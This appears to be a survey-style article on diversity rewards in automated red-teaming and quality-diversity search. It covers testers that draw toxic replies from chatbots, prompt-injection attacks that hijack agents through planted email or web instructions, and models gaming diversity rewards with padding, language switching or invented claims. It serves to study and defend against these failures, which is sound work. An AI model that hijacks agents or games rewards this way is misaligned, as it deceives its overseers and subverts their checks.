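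### Harmless replies that the classifier called toxic

The hardest target was LLaMA2-7b-chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained heavily to avoid toxic output. It had scored 0% toxic in official tests. The curiosity-driven tester found 196 prompts that led to replies the classifier scored as toxic.

Hong and colleagues published 14 of these exchanges. In one, the tester asks for the most important thing a child can do for a parent. LLaMA2 replies that the question is not coherent, since children can't provide any support, and the classifier gives this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. When the tester asks how many dogs can be in a litter, LLaMA2 replies that dogs can't be in a litter (67%). Another reply states that dogs and cats can't live in the same house (91%). In ten of the 14 exchanges, LLaMA2 replies that the question is incoherent or makes no sense.

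These replies are wrong and often silly, but hardly any are toxic. One possible exception is a reply that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences. Two features of the experiment probably combined to produce these replies. LLaMA2 was instructed to explain why if a question made no sense, and the classifier was trained on examples of subtle hate speech, where flat statements about what some group can't do are perhaps common. An explanation that children "are not capable of" something has the same form.

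The tester could therefore collect reward by asking odd questions about children, cooks, cats or anything else. Each question differed from those in its memory, yet could trigger the same classifier mistake. Perez and colleagues had already warned that flawed classifiers may produce many false positives. A novelty reward can make this worse, because it rewards the tester for each new way it finds to trigger the error. The gibberish penalty did not prevent this. Most of the 14 prompts are grammatical, though one repeats "in any way" five times.

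The 14 exchanges are a selection, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 196 were false alarms. For Dolly, we can make a rough estimate because Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 check 3,000 replies to each tester. They report that the classifier's precision was 0.71, meaning that GPT-4 agreed with 71% of its "toxic" verdicts. But their table of agreements lists 23.6% of replies as toxic according to both models and 20.9% as toxic according to the classifier alone, which implies that GPT-4 agreed with only 53%. Even the higher figure would mean that nearly three in ten of the rewarded finds were errors by GPT-4's standard. Scores from two other toxicity classifiers correlated closely with the first one's (0.95 and 0.92), but this is weak evidence of accuracy because similar classifiers can make similar mistakes.

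Hong and colleagues also compared the tester with people. Sixteen participants tried 100 prompts on LLaMA2, and none drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The sample is too small to support the researchers' view that this result shows the strength of automated testing. If the tester wrote 40,000 prompts, as it did for the other chatbots, its success rate was about 0.5%. People with the same success rate would have had a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 tries.

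The researchers did not sort the findings by type of failure or train a target model on them, so their results do not show how many faults the tester discovered.

### Enough toxicity instead of the most

Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to maximising the toxicity score. A reply scored at 0.96 earns a tester more than one scored at 0.83, although a developer would want to fix both, and the pursuit of the last few points favours whatever the classifier overrates. Their method, DiveR-CT, sets a target for average toxicity and spends the remaining effort on variety:

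$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)-\lambda_1\,(r^{*}-R(y))-\lambda_2\,(G(x)-g)\big]$$

Here $D$ contains the novelty terms, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, $r^{*}$ is the toxicity target, $G$ is the probability that the prompt is gibberish, and $g$ is the limit on $G$. While average toxicity is below the target, $\lambda_1$ rises and gives toxicity more weight. Once toxicity exceeds the target, $\lambda_1$ falls toward zero.

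DiveR-CT's other change is to measure each prompt's novelty against the 16 most similar earlier prompts. The prompts from curiosity-driven red-teaming drifted mostly in one direction in embedding space, while DiveR-CT's covered it more evenly.

DiveR-CT had a Self-BLEU diversity of 0.75, against 0.57 for the curious tester, when both methods succeeded about 87% of the time. Both of DiveR-CT's changes to the curious tester seem to have helped. At success rates between 44% and 49%, an embedding-based version of the Vendi Score was 0.083 for the curious tester, 0.102 with nearest-neighbour novelty added, and 0.128 for the full method.

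A toxicity target doesn't correct the classifier's errors, so a harmless refusal scored at 0.85 still meets a target of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues tested for such errors by rescoring every method's finds with a second classifier that wasn't used in training. The success rate of plain reinforcement learning fell sharply. DiveR-CT's finds held up better than those of other methods with similar scores from the first classifier, which suggests that fewer of them depended on that classifier's quirks.

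The DiveR-CT paper did not count kinds of failure, but it did report a new one. Under a safety classifier with finer categories, DiveR-CT found prompts related to cybersecurity, which neither of the other testers found. The researchers also trained a separate small chatbot to refuse each tester's successful prompts, then tried the chatbots on three outside collections of attacks. The one trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted the attacks best, followed by those trained on prompts from the curious tester and from plain reinforcement learning, in that order. So novelty rewards improved protection against unseen prompts in this experiment. The researchers checked that the chatbots kept their general abilities, but used multiple-choice tests, which wouldn't reveal whether a chatbot had begun to refuse harmless requests.

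### Giving the tester a different goal each time

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to specify the variety in advance. A language model first generates a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging the reply, such as "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The tester then receives one goal at a time and earns a reward for achieving it.

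In the full version, the tester makes several attempts at each goal and earns a reward for changing its style between them:

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos(s_t,s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the embedding of attempt $t$ after the researchers removed the part explained by the goal embeddings. The remainder is meant to represent style. The researchers also penalised length, because the tester had learned to raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text.

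In the main experiment the target was GPT-4 Turbo. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged the reply, and the researchers separately checked whether the reply met the assigned goal:

| Tester | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Reply flagged | Assigned goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
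| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Generated goals, several attempts with style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

Curiosity-driven red-teaming scored four times as high as plain reinforcement learning on both diversity measures, but Beutel and colleagues write that its attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye". Its success rate was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three runs.

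The last column is the closest this experiment comes to counting kinds of failure, and the new method scores poorly on it too. The tester usually drew something objectionable from GPT-4 Turbo, but rarely what its goal specified. Its reward averaged the goal check with the general moderation score, and the tester largely learned to raise the moderation score alone. The style reward made attacks look more different from each other, but the version that used it met its goals less often than the single-attempt version. In a second experiment, where the goal check was the only measure of success, the full method met its goals 35% of the time.

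The researchers did not train a target model on what they found. They also warn that a tester can appear successful by exposing weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, which fits the LLaMA2 exchanges.

### Fixing faults as the tester finds them

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) argue that a tester rewarded for novelty against a fixed target often still finds only a few easy kinds of harm. In *Active Attacks*, they periodically train the target to refuse all the attacks found so far, so rewording those attacks should no longer earn reward. They then reset the tester to its initial state so that it doesn't keep producing attacks that no longer work.

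To compare methods, they trained four small chatbots on each tester's finds and attacked them with prompts from various red-teaming methods. On average, the chatbots resisted 81.5% of attacks after training on finds from plain reinforcement learning and 82.9% after training on those from a novelty-rewarded tester. Each figure has a standard error or deviation of about three points, so the difference is not clear. The chatbots resisted 91.0% when trained on finds from the existing method they built on, which samples prompts in proportion to a reward instead of maximising it, and 99.7% when that method was combined with the repairs and resets.

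This is less favourable to novelty rewards than the result from Zhao and colleagues, who used a smaller target and different attack collections. Yun and colleagues also used a safety classifier to sort the attacks by category of harm, and report that their method covered the categories more widely. Their strongest evidence is that their tester succeeded 31.28% of the time against a chatbot trained on the older method's attacks, while the older tester succeeded 0.07% of the time against a chatbot trained on theirs. The resistance figures alone would be less convincing, since a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%.

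Updating the target does not always keep a tester's attacks varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a tester and a target in alternation, rewarding only success. Over three runs, the embedding spread among the tester's attacks on the same subject fell by 37% to 39%. One of seven strategy families grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. The attacks also became longer, which lowers embedding distance, but the spread still fell by about 30% among attacks of similar length. Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below the similarity cutoff for near-duplicates, so a low count of duplicates doesn't prove variety.

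The repairs in this experiment were probably too weak. The tester's median success rate against the *current* target rose from about 4% to 40%, so old attacks may never have stopped working. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the target delayed the narrowing, but runs with and without updates converged by the 24th iteration. Neither experiment used a diversity reward. Tava's tester also kept what it had learned from round to round, whereas Yun and colleagues reset theirs.

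### Rewarding a new strategy

Several recent projects reward new kinds of attack rather than new text. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that prompts with different embeddings may still share an attack style or risk category, and it rewards variety in styles and categories instead. Any extra reward can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that in some runs a diversity reward made the red-teaming model's attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but that other runs collapsed and produced very poor models.

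*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether red-teaming finds new strategies or new wordings. It studies agents that read emails or web pages in which an attacker has planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task in a simulated environment, so false alarms are much less likely than with a toxicity score. Two earlier testers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, had used diversity rewards or entropy bonuses. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could earn its diversity rewards by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

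For each successful attack, PIPETTE has a language model describe how the attack works, leaving out details of the particular task. It compresses these descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. A grader then rates how completely the known strategies explain a new attack, on a scale $E$ from 0 to 1, and the tester receives

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}}=S\,(1-E)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A reworded old attack has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing, and so does a strange attack that fails. The dictionary is rebuilt at intervals and keeps its old entries, so the tester can't profit for long from one new strategy or return to an old one.

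He and colleagues then trained agents on the attacks each tester found, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. They tested the agents on unfamiliar tasks against three attack methods not seen in training. The last two columns give the share of tasks on which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent, so lower is better.

| Agent and source of finds | Successful attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
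|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The attacks PIPETTE collected gave the best protection in all four comparisons. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, since PISmith collected more than RL-Hammer and its attacks gave worse protection in three of the four.

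He and colleagues measured how well each tester's strategies explained a separate set of attacks, but they did not count distinct faults. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This measure favours PIPETTE, which was trained to lower the same grader's scores on its own attacks. The protection results don't depend on that grader, but each percentage comes from only 40 tasks. The gap between 27.5% and 20.0% is three tasks, and that between 12.5% and 2.5% is four.

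## Does sorting prompts into an archive of niches produce real variety?

An archive of niches stores the best prompt found so far in each of many labelled categories. It guarantees variety only in the labels, which its designer chooses, so a full archive can still consist largely of near-copies. Its main advantage is that each prompt competes only with others in its own category. This makes it harder for one successful idea to take over, as happened when questions about being invisible came to dominate the output of an early tester model trained by reinforcement learning.

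### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

*Novelty search*, a method from evolutionary computing, ignores the goal during the search and selects only for difference. The user describes the behaviour of a candidate $x$ as a list of numbers $b(x)$. The candidate's novelty is then its average distance from the $k$ most similar earlier candidates:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert b(x)-b(x_i)\rVert$$

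This can beat goal-directed search when the route to a good solution passes through bad ones. However, it works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large, as Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out. They introduced an algorithm called *MAP-Elites*, which brings quality back in. The user picks a few dimensions, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into bands to form a grid of cells. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

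1. Pick a stored solution at random and make a changed copy.
2. Measure the copy's features to see which cell it belongs in.
3. Store it if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant.

A cell may stay empty because no solution can have that cell's features or because the search hasn't found one. A good solution for one cell often descends from a solution in a distant cell, which is a reason to search all the cells together. Mouret and Clune write that the stored solutions are diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space".

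The usual summary of an archive, its *QD score* (for quality-diversity), adds up the best quality $f$ in every filled cell $c$:

$$\text{QD score}=\sum_{c}\ \max_{x:\,b(x)=c} f(x)$$

Suppose a grid has 100 cells, quality runs from 0 to 1, and the total score is the sum of quality across cells. One template, lightly reworded to suit each label, could earn 0.9 in every cell and score 90. Forty different ideas of perfect quality, each in its own cell, would score 40. A higher score indicates more variety only if different labels correspond to different ideas.

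Filling every cell of the grid with a high-quality solution does not guarantee an even spread of designs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells probably share much of their underlying design.

### Three steps on a grid of trivia questions

Researchers apply MAP-Elites to text by having one language model rewrite stored prompts and another judge the results. Suppose a developer wants trivia questions that a small chatbot gets wrong, and sorts them into a grid by topic and question word. The cell for food and "where" contains "Where did people first drink tea?" In the history row, the "where" cell is empty. The "when" cell contains a question about when the Hundred Years' War ended, which the chatbot gets right. The "who" cell contains a question about who the first Roman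 emperor was, which the chatbot wrongly answers with "Julius Caesar".

1. The program draws the tea question and picks the cell for history and "where". A language model writes "Where did American colonists throw tea into a harbour in 1773?" The chatbot answers "New York" instead of Boston. The cell is empty, so the question goes in.
2. The program draws the new question and picks the cell for history and "when". The rewritten question is "When did the Boston Tea Party take place?" The chatbot answers "1776". The judge prefers this question to the one about the Hundred Years' War, which the chatbot got right, so the new question replaces it.
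3. The program draws the Tea Party question and picks the cell for history and "who". The rewritten question is "Who dumped the tea at Boston?" The chatbot answers "British soldiers". The judge considers this a worse mistake than "Julius Caesar", so the new question replaces the one about Rome.

The first step shows the method at its best, because a question about drinks led to a mistake in history. But after the third step, the history row is full of successful questions about a single event. The search also discarded an unrelated mistake, because each cell holds only one question.

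### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first work to use quality-diversity search to find prompts that make language models misbehave. Its main grid crosses ten risk categories with ten attack styles, giving 100 cells. Unlike MAP-Elites, the method chooses a cell first, favoring those whose current prompts work badly, and then instructs a language model to write a prompt for it. This keeps the writing model from neglecting whole categories and avoids the need for a classifier, which might mislabel prompts. But the label records only what the model was instructed to write, and nothing confirms that the prompt fits. The judge can't enforce the label because it compares only the target model's replies and is not given the prompts.

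After 2,000 iterations against two Llama chatbots, about 92% of the stored prompts drew replies that GPT-4 rated as unsafe, compared with 98% for two chatbots with weaker safeguards. A second classifier, Llama Guard, counted a success only if the reply matched the prompt's assigned risk category, and the success rate for Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%. This suggests that the risk labels are mostly accurate, but the researchers report no similar check for attack styles.

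The search also found more successful prompts when it borrowed across categories than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells.

When the researchers replaced the judge's pairwise comparisons with Llama Guard's numerical score, the prompts did better on Llama Guard's evaluation but worse on GPT-4's. The scores soon reached their maximum of 1, after which the archive hardly changed.

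The most revealing test concerns near-copies. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discard a rewritten prompt if its word sequences overlap too much with those of the prompt it came from, which removes about 24% of them. They also ran the search without this filter:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (higher means more overlap) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
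| Compression ratio (higher means more repetition) | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells, so the archive was more successful but much more repetitive. The grid alone didn't ensure real variety. The filter helped, but it compares a prompt only with its parent, so prompts with different parents can still resemble each other. It also checks only wording, so "When did the Boston Tea Party take place?" would pass easily.

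Another experiment comes closer to counting faults. The researchers used Rainbow Teaming to write ten prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. They compared it with PAIR, an established method, using the same language model to write the prompts. According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 behaviours and PAIR on 11. According to the benchmark's own classifier, which was much stricter, the figures were 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming led in both cases, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the classifier.

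Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model answers worse than a larger one, using a grid of ten topics, four question words and ten length bands. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch, and its questions overlapped less, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 rather than 0.60.

A filled cell doesn't always contain a successful question, because a failed question can be stored in an empty cell as material for later rewrites. Failed questions have a quality of 0.1 and successful ones a quality of 1. The average quality was 0.91, or 0.79 when questions were written from scratch. If these averages cover only filled cells, about 90% and 77% of the stored questions succeeded.

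In this grid, sorting by question word is more useful than sorting by length. In one published example, the small model answered a "where" question with "Galileo", a person rather than a place. Sorting by question word could help a developer notice this kind of mistake. Padding a question moves it to a new length cell without testing any new knowledge.

### What training on the prompts achieved

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. PAIR's success rate on the public benchmark also fell, from 14% to zero. The training hardly changed the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge, or a reward model's rating of its helpfulness on ordinary requests.

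The researchers then ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The 0.3% figure therefore greatly understates the weaknesses that remained. The test archives came from the same grid, rewriting model and target as the training archives, so they probably contained similar attacks. A new search could adapt to the retrained model and find attacks that were missing from the first 12 archives.

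Even so, reducing the success rate of a fresh search from 92% to 39% is a substantial improvement. Developers have also used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

### More prompts per cell

A grid with one prompt per cell discards good prompts, as the question about Rome showed. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt that a safety classifier scores above a threshold. Against one target, Ministral-8B, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts, about 104 per cell, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100 in total, one per cell.

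They report that diversity stayed about the same, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no overlap in words. But they calculated this from only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too long. So the figure doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts contain new ideas or rewordings. Comparing a random sample of a few hundred would have given a quick estimate.

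The success rates also call for caution. On one set of starting prompts for Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus's best prompts succeeded 95.6% of the time, against 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. But RainbowPlus selects prompts by a classifier's score, which led to gaming in Samvelyan and colleagues' test, and Dang and colleagues measured success with a larger classifier from the same family. Some of the successes may therefore exploit weaknesses that both classifiers share.

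Dang and colleagues also ran a test in which rewordings can't inflate the count, because each of 400 harmful requests counts at most once, however many successful prompts come from it. Averaged over 12 models, RainbowPlus succeeded on 81.1% of the requests, compared with 77.2% for the strongest of nine other methods. This lead is much smaller than the hundredfold increase in prompts might suggest, although Rainbow Teaming was not among the nine.

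### One request in many cells

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) sorted prompts into a grid of six ways to frame a request, six ways to encode its text and six bands of length. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells. Every filled cell contained the same vague placeholder request, so the prompts varied only in framing, encoding and length.

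This is a reasonable way to test a safety filter, and the labels make the results easy to use. Mitra found that the most effective combinations of framing and encoding differed between models, so a developer can see which ones to defend against. The results provide little evidence about whether the models would help with different kinds of harm.

A filled cell is also weak evidence of a fault in the target model. A program scored each reply by looking for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from a sample of 50 replies that it was wrong about 12% of the time. A high score means that the program detected no refusal. It does not show that the reply was harmful, and Mitra states that the experiments produced no actual harmful output. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no cell scored above "ambiguous", but the archive still stored those prompts because MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate in each cell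 even if it fails.

### Groups without a grid

If fixed labels are the problem, groups can instead be formed from the prompts themselves. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tried this with two measures of similarity. One compared embeddings, and the other used a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. The *leader* method puts a prompt in a group if it is close enough to the group's best member. The *chain* method joins prompts through close neighbours, so two very different prompts can share a group if enough intermediate prompts connect them.

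They ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run:

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Typical number of groups | Typical score of top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |

The top prompts became more alike during the search in every version, and the versions with more groups didn't consistently end with more varied top prompts. The differences in score may be due to chance, since scores varied widely between runs.

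The choice of similarity measure had a clearer effect. In a separate test on 3,139 stored prompts, the chain method put 1.7% of grouped prompts with prompts on other topics when it measured similarity by embeddings, and 80.6% when it measured similarity by implication.

In the search itself, the chain method with embeddings produced 21 groups in the highest score band, covering 20 topics. With implication, the same band contained 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a group counts once however many variants it contains, while every ungrouped prompt counts separately. The 21 groups also seem to be a total for all ten runs, since a typical run had only three groups scoring above 0.8. Each run would then have about two topics in the top band.

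Shelar and Desell's results suggest that removing the grid only means the designer must choose a similarity measure instead of labels. PIPETTE, which builds its list of strategies from successful attacks, has a similar limitation because it relies on a language model to determine what counts as the same strategy.

### Stories, opinions and poems

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, applied the same kind of search to creative writing. In one task, a language model wrote stories about a spy and a politician. A second model placed each story on a scale from horror to romance, divided into 20 bands, and rated its quality. In another task, the scale ran from negative to positive opinions about eating vegetables. The search had higher QD scores than all the simpler methods they tested, based on the judging model's ratings.

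Human raters saw much less difference. Two people read each text without knowing which method had produced it, rated its quality from 1 to 5, and sorted it into one of three broad categories:

| Method | QD score from human ratings | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Archive search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |

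The fixed prompt contained three hand-written examples that covered the range of the scale. Sampling from it repeatedly did almost as well as the archive search, and its texts had higher ratings. The study probably couldn't have detected a large advantage in variety, because raters saw only five texts from each set, deliberately chosen from different parts of the scale. So it doesn't contradict the automated result, but it gives little reason to think that readers would notice the difference. The raters were the researchers and some of their colleagues.

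The hand-written examples seem to matter more than the archive. When Bradley and colleagues started the archive search without them, average quality fell from 3.90 to 2.23.

The judge was also vulnerable to gaming. People's ratings generally rose with the judge's scores, but not among texts scoring above 0.995. Judging by embeddings was worse. In one version of the vegetable task, the program measured quality by embedding similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts closely resembled that phrase. People rated this version's texts 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 when a language model judged quality.

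Bradley and colleagues also tried rejecting any text that shared too much wording with earlier ones. This filled more cells than several other simple methods, but the texts were poor and the QD scores low. Novelty search on the labelled scales did better, which suggests that it helps to specify the kind of difference wanted. People may be less impressed by variety among bad texts. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest this is why human raters gave one story-writing method less credit for diversity than the automated measure did.

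GPT-4 wrote and judged poems for a grid of five forms and five tones. The archive search scored 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. A version that told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for in each rewrite did better, because the original search had left some cells empty, including some for limericks. But asking GPT-4 for new poems with randomly chosen forms and tones worked about as well. Much of the benefit evidently came from naming the categories, which doesn't require an archive.

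Naming categories can narrow the results in other ways. When Bradley and colleagues sorted the spy stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two interacted. Such a story could still score highest in its cell, although anyone who asked for a story about a spy and a politician would probably expect them to meet.

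## How do models earn a diversity reward without saying anything new?

Models usually earn a diversity reward by changing something that the quality check doesn't measure. They add irrelevant text after a correct answer, switch languages, or put an old problem in a new setting. Most of this output is fluent, unlike the noise that a strong entropy bonus can cause. These tricks tend to emerge in training before new ideas do, because a model varies its wording in almost every answer but rarely uses a new approach.

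### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

Chen and colleagues used their determinant-based diversity reward to train a small maths model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. At first, the quality reward came from a program that checked the final answer. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the model must find the total. It correctly answers 110, then starts on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of $5+5^2+\dots+5^{2005}$.

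The program ignored everything after the answer, so extra text couldn't make the answer wrong, but the embedding covered the whole text. Four identical solutions could therefore look varied if each ended with a different unrelated problem.

To fix this, the researchers multiplied the diversity score by the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the response's, so that changing the subject would reduce the reward. When asked for the total length of Bobby's lunches and breaks, the model trained with this new reward correctly answered five hours. It then invented and solved a second problem, about how long Bobby must walk his dog. The invented problem gives two conflicting rules for the length of the walks, and the solution ignores one of them. Similarity to the prompt is a poor test of relevance, since a copy of the prompt would get the highest possible similarity score.

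The model presented its answer to the dog problem, 14 minutes, in the same format as its answer to the real problem. The grading program presumably read the first answer, since it would have marked the response wrong if it had read the last. Reading the last answer would have blocked this example, but a model could get around that by repeating its answer to the real problem at the end.

The exploit disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the program with a learned reward model that scores the whole response. However, such a reward model helps only if quality earns more reward than diversity. The researchers normally add the identity matrix to the similarity matrix before taking the determinant, which gives four unrelated answers 1.16 more reward than four copies of one answer. In one test they added only a tenth of the identity matrix, which raised this difference to 5.88. They had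 scaled quality scores to a maximum of about 1 per answer, so four answers could earn only about 4 for quality. On general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96%, and the average quality score, before scaling, fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

Li and colleagues saw a similar exploit in maths when they replaced Darling's semantic classifier with a count of word sequences. The diversity of answer $i$ became

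$$\mathrm{Div}_i=\frac{U_i}{C_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of four-word sequences in the answer and $U_i$ is the number that appear in none of the other seven answers. They multiplied this by 1 if the final answer was correct and by 0 if it was wrong.

In the published example, the model solves a geometry problem, gives the answer 8 and keeps writing. Under headings such as "Identifying Tough Parts" and "What I Learned", it describes its choice of coordinates as "fuzzy", discusses similar problems and rates this one "on the harder side of easy".

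Suppose a correct solution has 300 four-word sequences, of which 120 appear in no other answer. Its reward is 120/300, or 0.40. If the model adds remarks containing another 200 sequences, none of which appear in other answers, the reward rises to 320/500, or 0.64. Because the formula divides by length, added text raises the reward only if it has a higher share of unusual sequences than the solution, as these remarks do.

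### Switching languages

Li and colleagues also found answers in other languages under the same reward. A translated solution gets a high score even if every step is the same. If all eight answers switched to the same language, they would lose most of this advantage, so the reward favours mixing languages over switching entirely to one.

Semantic measures can also reward answers that say nothing new. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that trains a model to answer as several numbered "roles" and rewards each answer for its embedding distance from the nearest other answer. MoDA also penalises answers in the wrong language. Without this penalty, the model mixed languages in some cases, which lowered quality. It probably did so because embedding models place a translation some distance from the original, especially if they were trained mostly on English.

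Foreign words in a model's output don't prove that it is gaming a diversity reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found non-English tokens in stories by a model that had no diversity reward and learned from its own checks of its work. That model also repeated word sequences more after training, with its repetition score rising from 11.51 to 13.58. To tell how much the diversity reward contributed to language switching in Li and colleagues' experiment, we would need to know how often the model switched languages without it.

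### What the exploits cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues compared the two versions of their reward with plain GRPO on four sets of competition problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × unshared word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × difference in meaning | 26.9% | 61.0% |

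The word-sequence reward lowered pass@1 by 0.9 points and raised pass@128 by 1.0. Neither difference is clearly real, because three of the four sets have only 30 problems. Accuracy probably held up because the model's extra remarks were rewarded only when it also solved the problem. The larger drawback of the word-sequence reward is that it missed the gains from the semantic reward, which added 3.5 points to pass@1 and 7.6 to pass@128.

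The semantic reward has a milder version of the same weakness. When Li and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for a number between 1 and 100, it gave 53 four times. After training with Darling it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, which is an improvement. But it also added an explanation to each number, and three of the four described the number as the output of a "cryptographically strong" random number generator, which was almost certainly made up. Li and colleagues count the varied explanations for repeated numbers as a further gain in variety, but a second explanation for 53 doesn't help a user who wanted a number.

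### Variety within a single answer

In an earlier case, a model repeated itself within one text instead of producing several similar texts. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to explain its answers to questions. Their method, MARIO, uses several rewards at once, but in one experiment on yes-or-no questions, the reward was the probability that a larger model would classify the explanation as factually correct. A model can easily avoid saying anything false by repeating a true statement. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

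The researchers then added a reward for lexical diversity:

$$D=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\frac{U_n}{C_n}$$

Here $C_n$ is the number of $n$-word sequences in the explanation and $U_n$ is the number of different ones. If we ignore punctuation, the snow leopard explanation scores only 0.22. The repetition stopped, but the explanations became incomplete. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, the model generated only a definition of hypothermia as a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat, and left out that Venus is hot. A single true sentence with no repeated phrases gets the maximum diversity score and does well on factual accuracy, and neither reward depends on whether the explanation answers the question. Ramnath and colleagues give examples of these failures but do not say how common they were.

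A similar reward was more useful in a Danish experiment in *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to write grammatical text, using scores from a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. Lexical diversity had a weight of only 10%. When they removed it, the training parser still accepted 98.5% of the outputs, but a second parser gave noticeably lower scores. The gap between the two parsers rose from 0.10 to 0.22, just past the paper's 0.20 limit for detecting reward hacking.

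The diversity reward probably worked better here because it targeted the exploit the researchers expected. A model can satisfy a parser with repetitive text, which a count of different words detects. The task also only required continuing a sentence grammatically, so the model had no explanation to leave unfinished.

### Two cities instead of one

A model can also earn a diversity reward by alternating between the same few answers, as in Chen and colleagues' city-recommendation test. This table counts the cities in 100 answers from each version of the model. The last column gives the chance that two new answers would name the same city if the model kept recommending cities in these proportions.

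| Training reward | Cities recommended | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 94% |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 38% |
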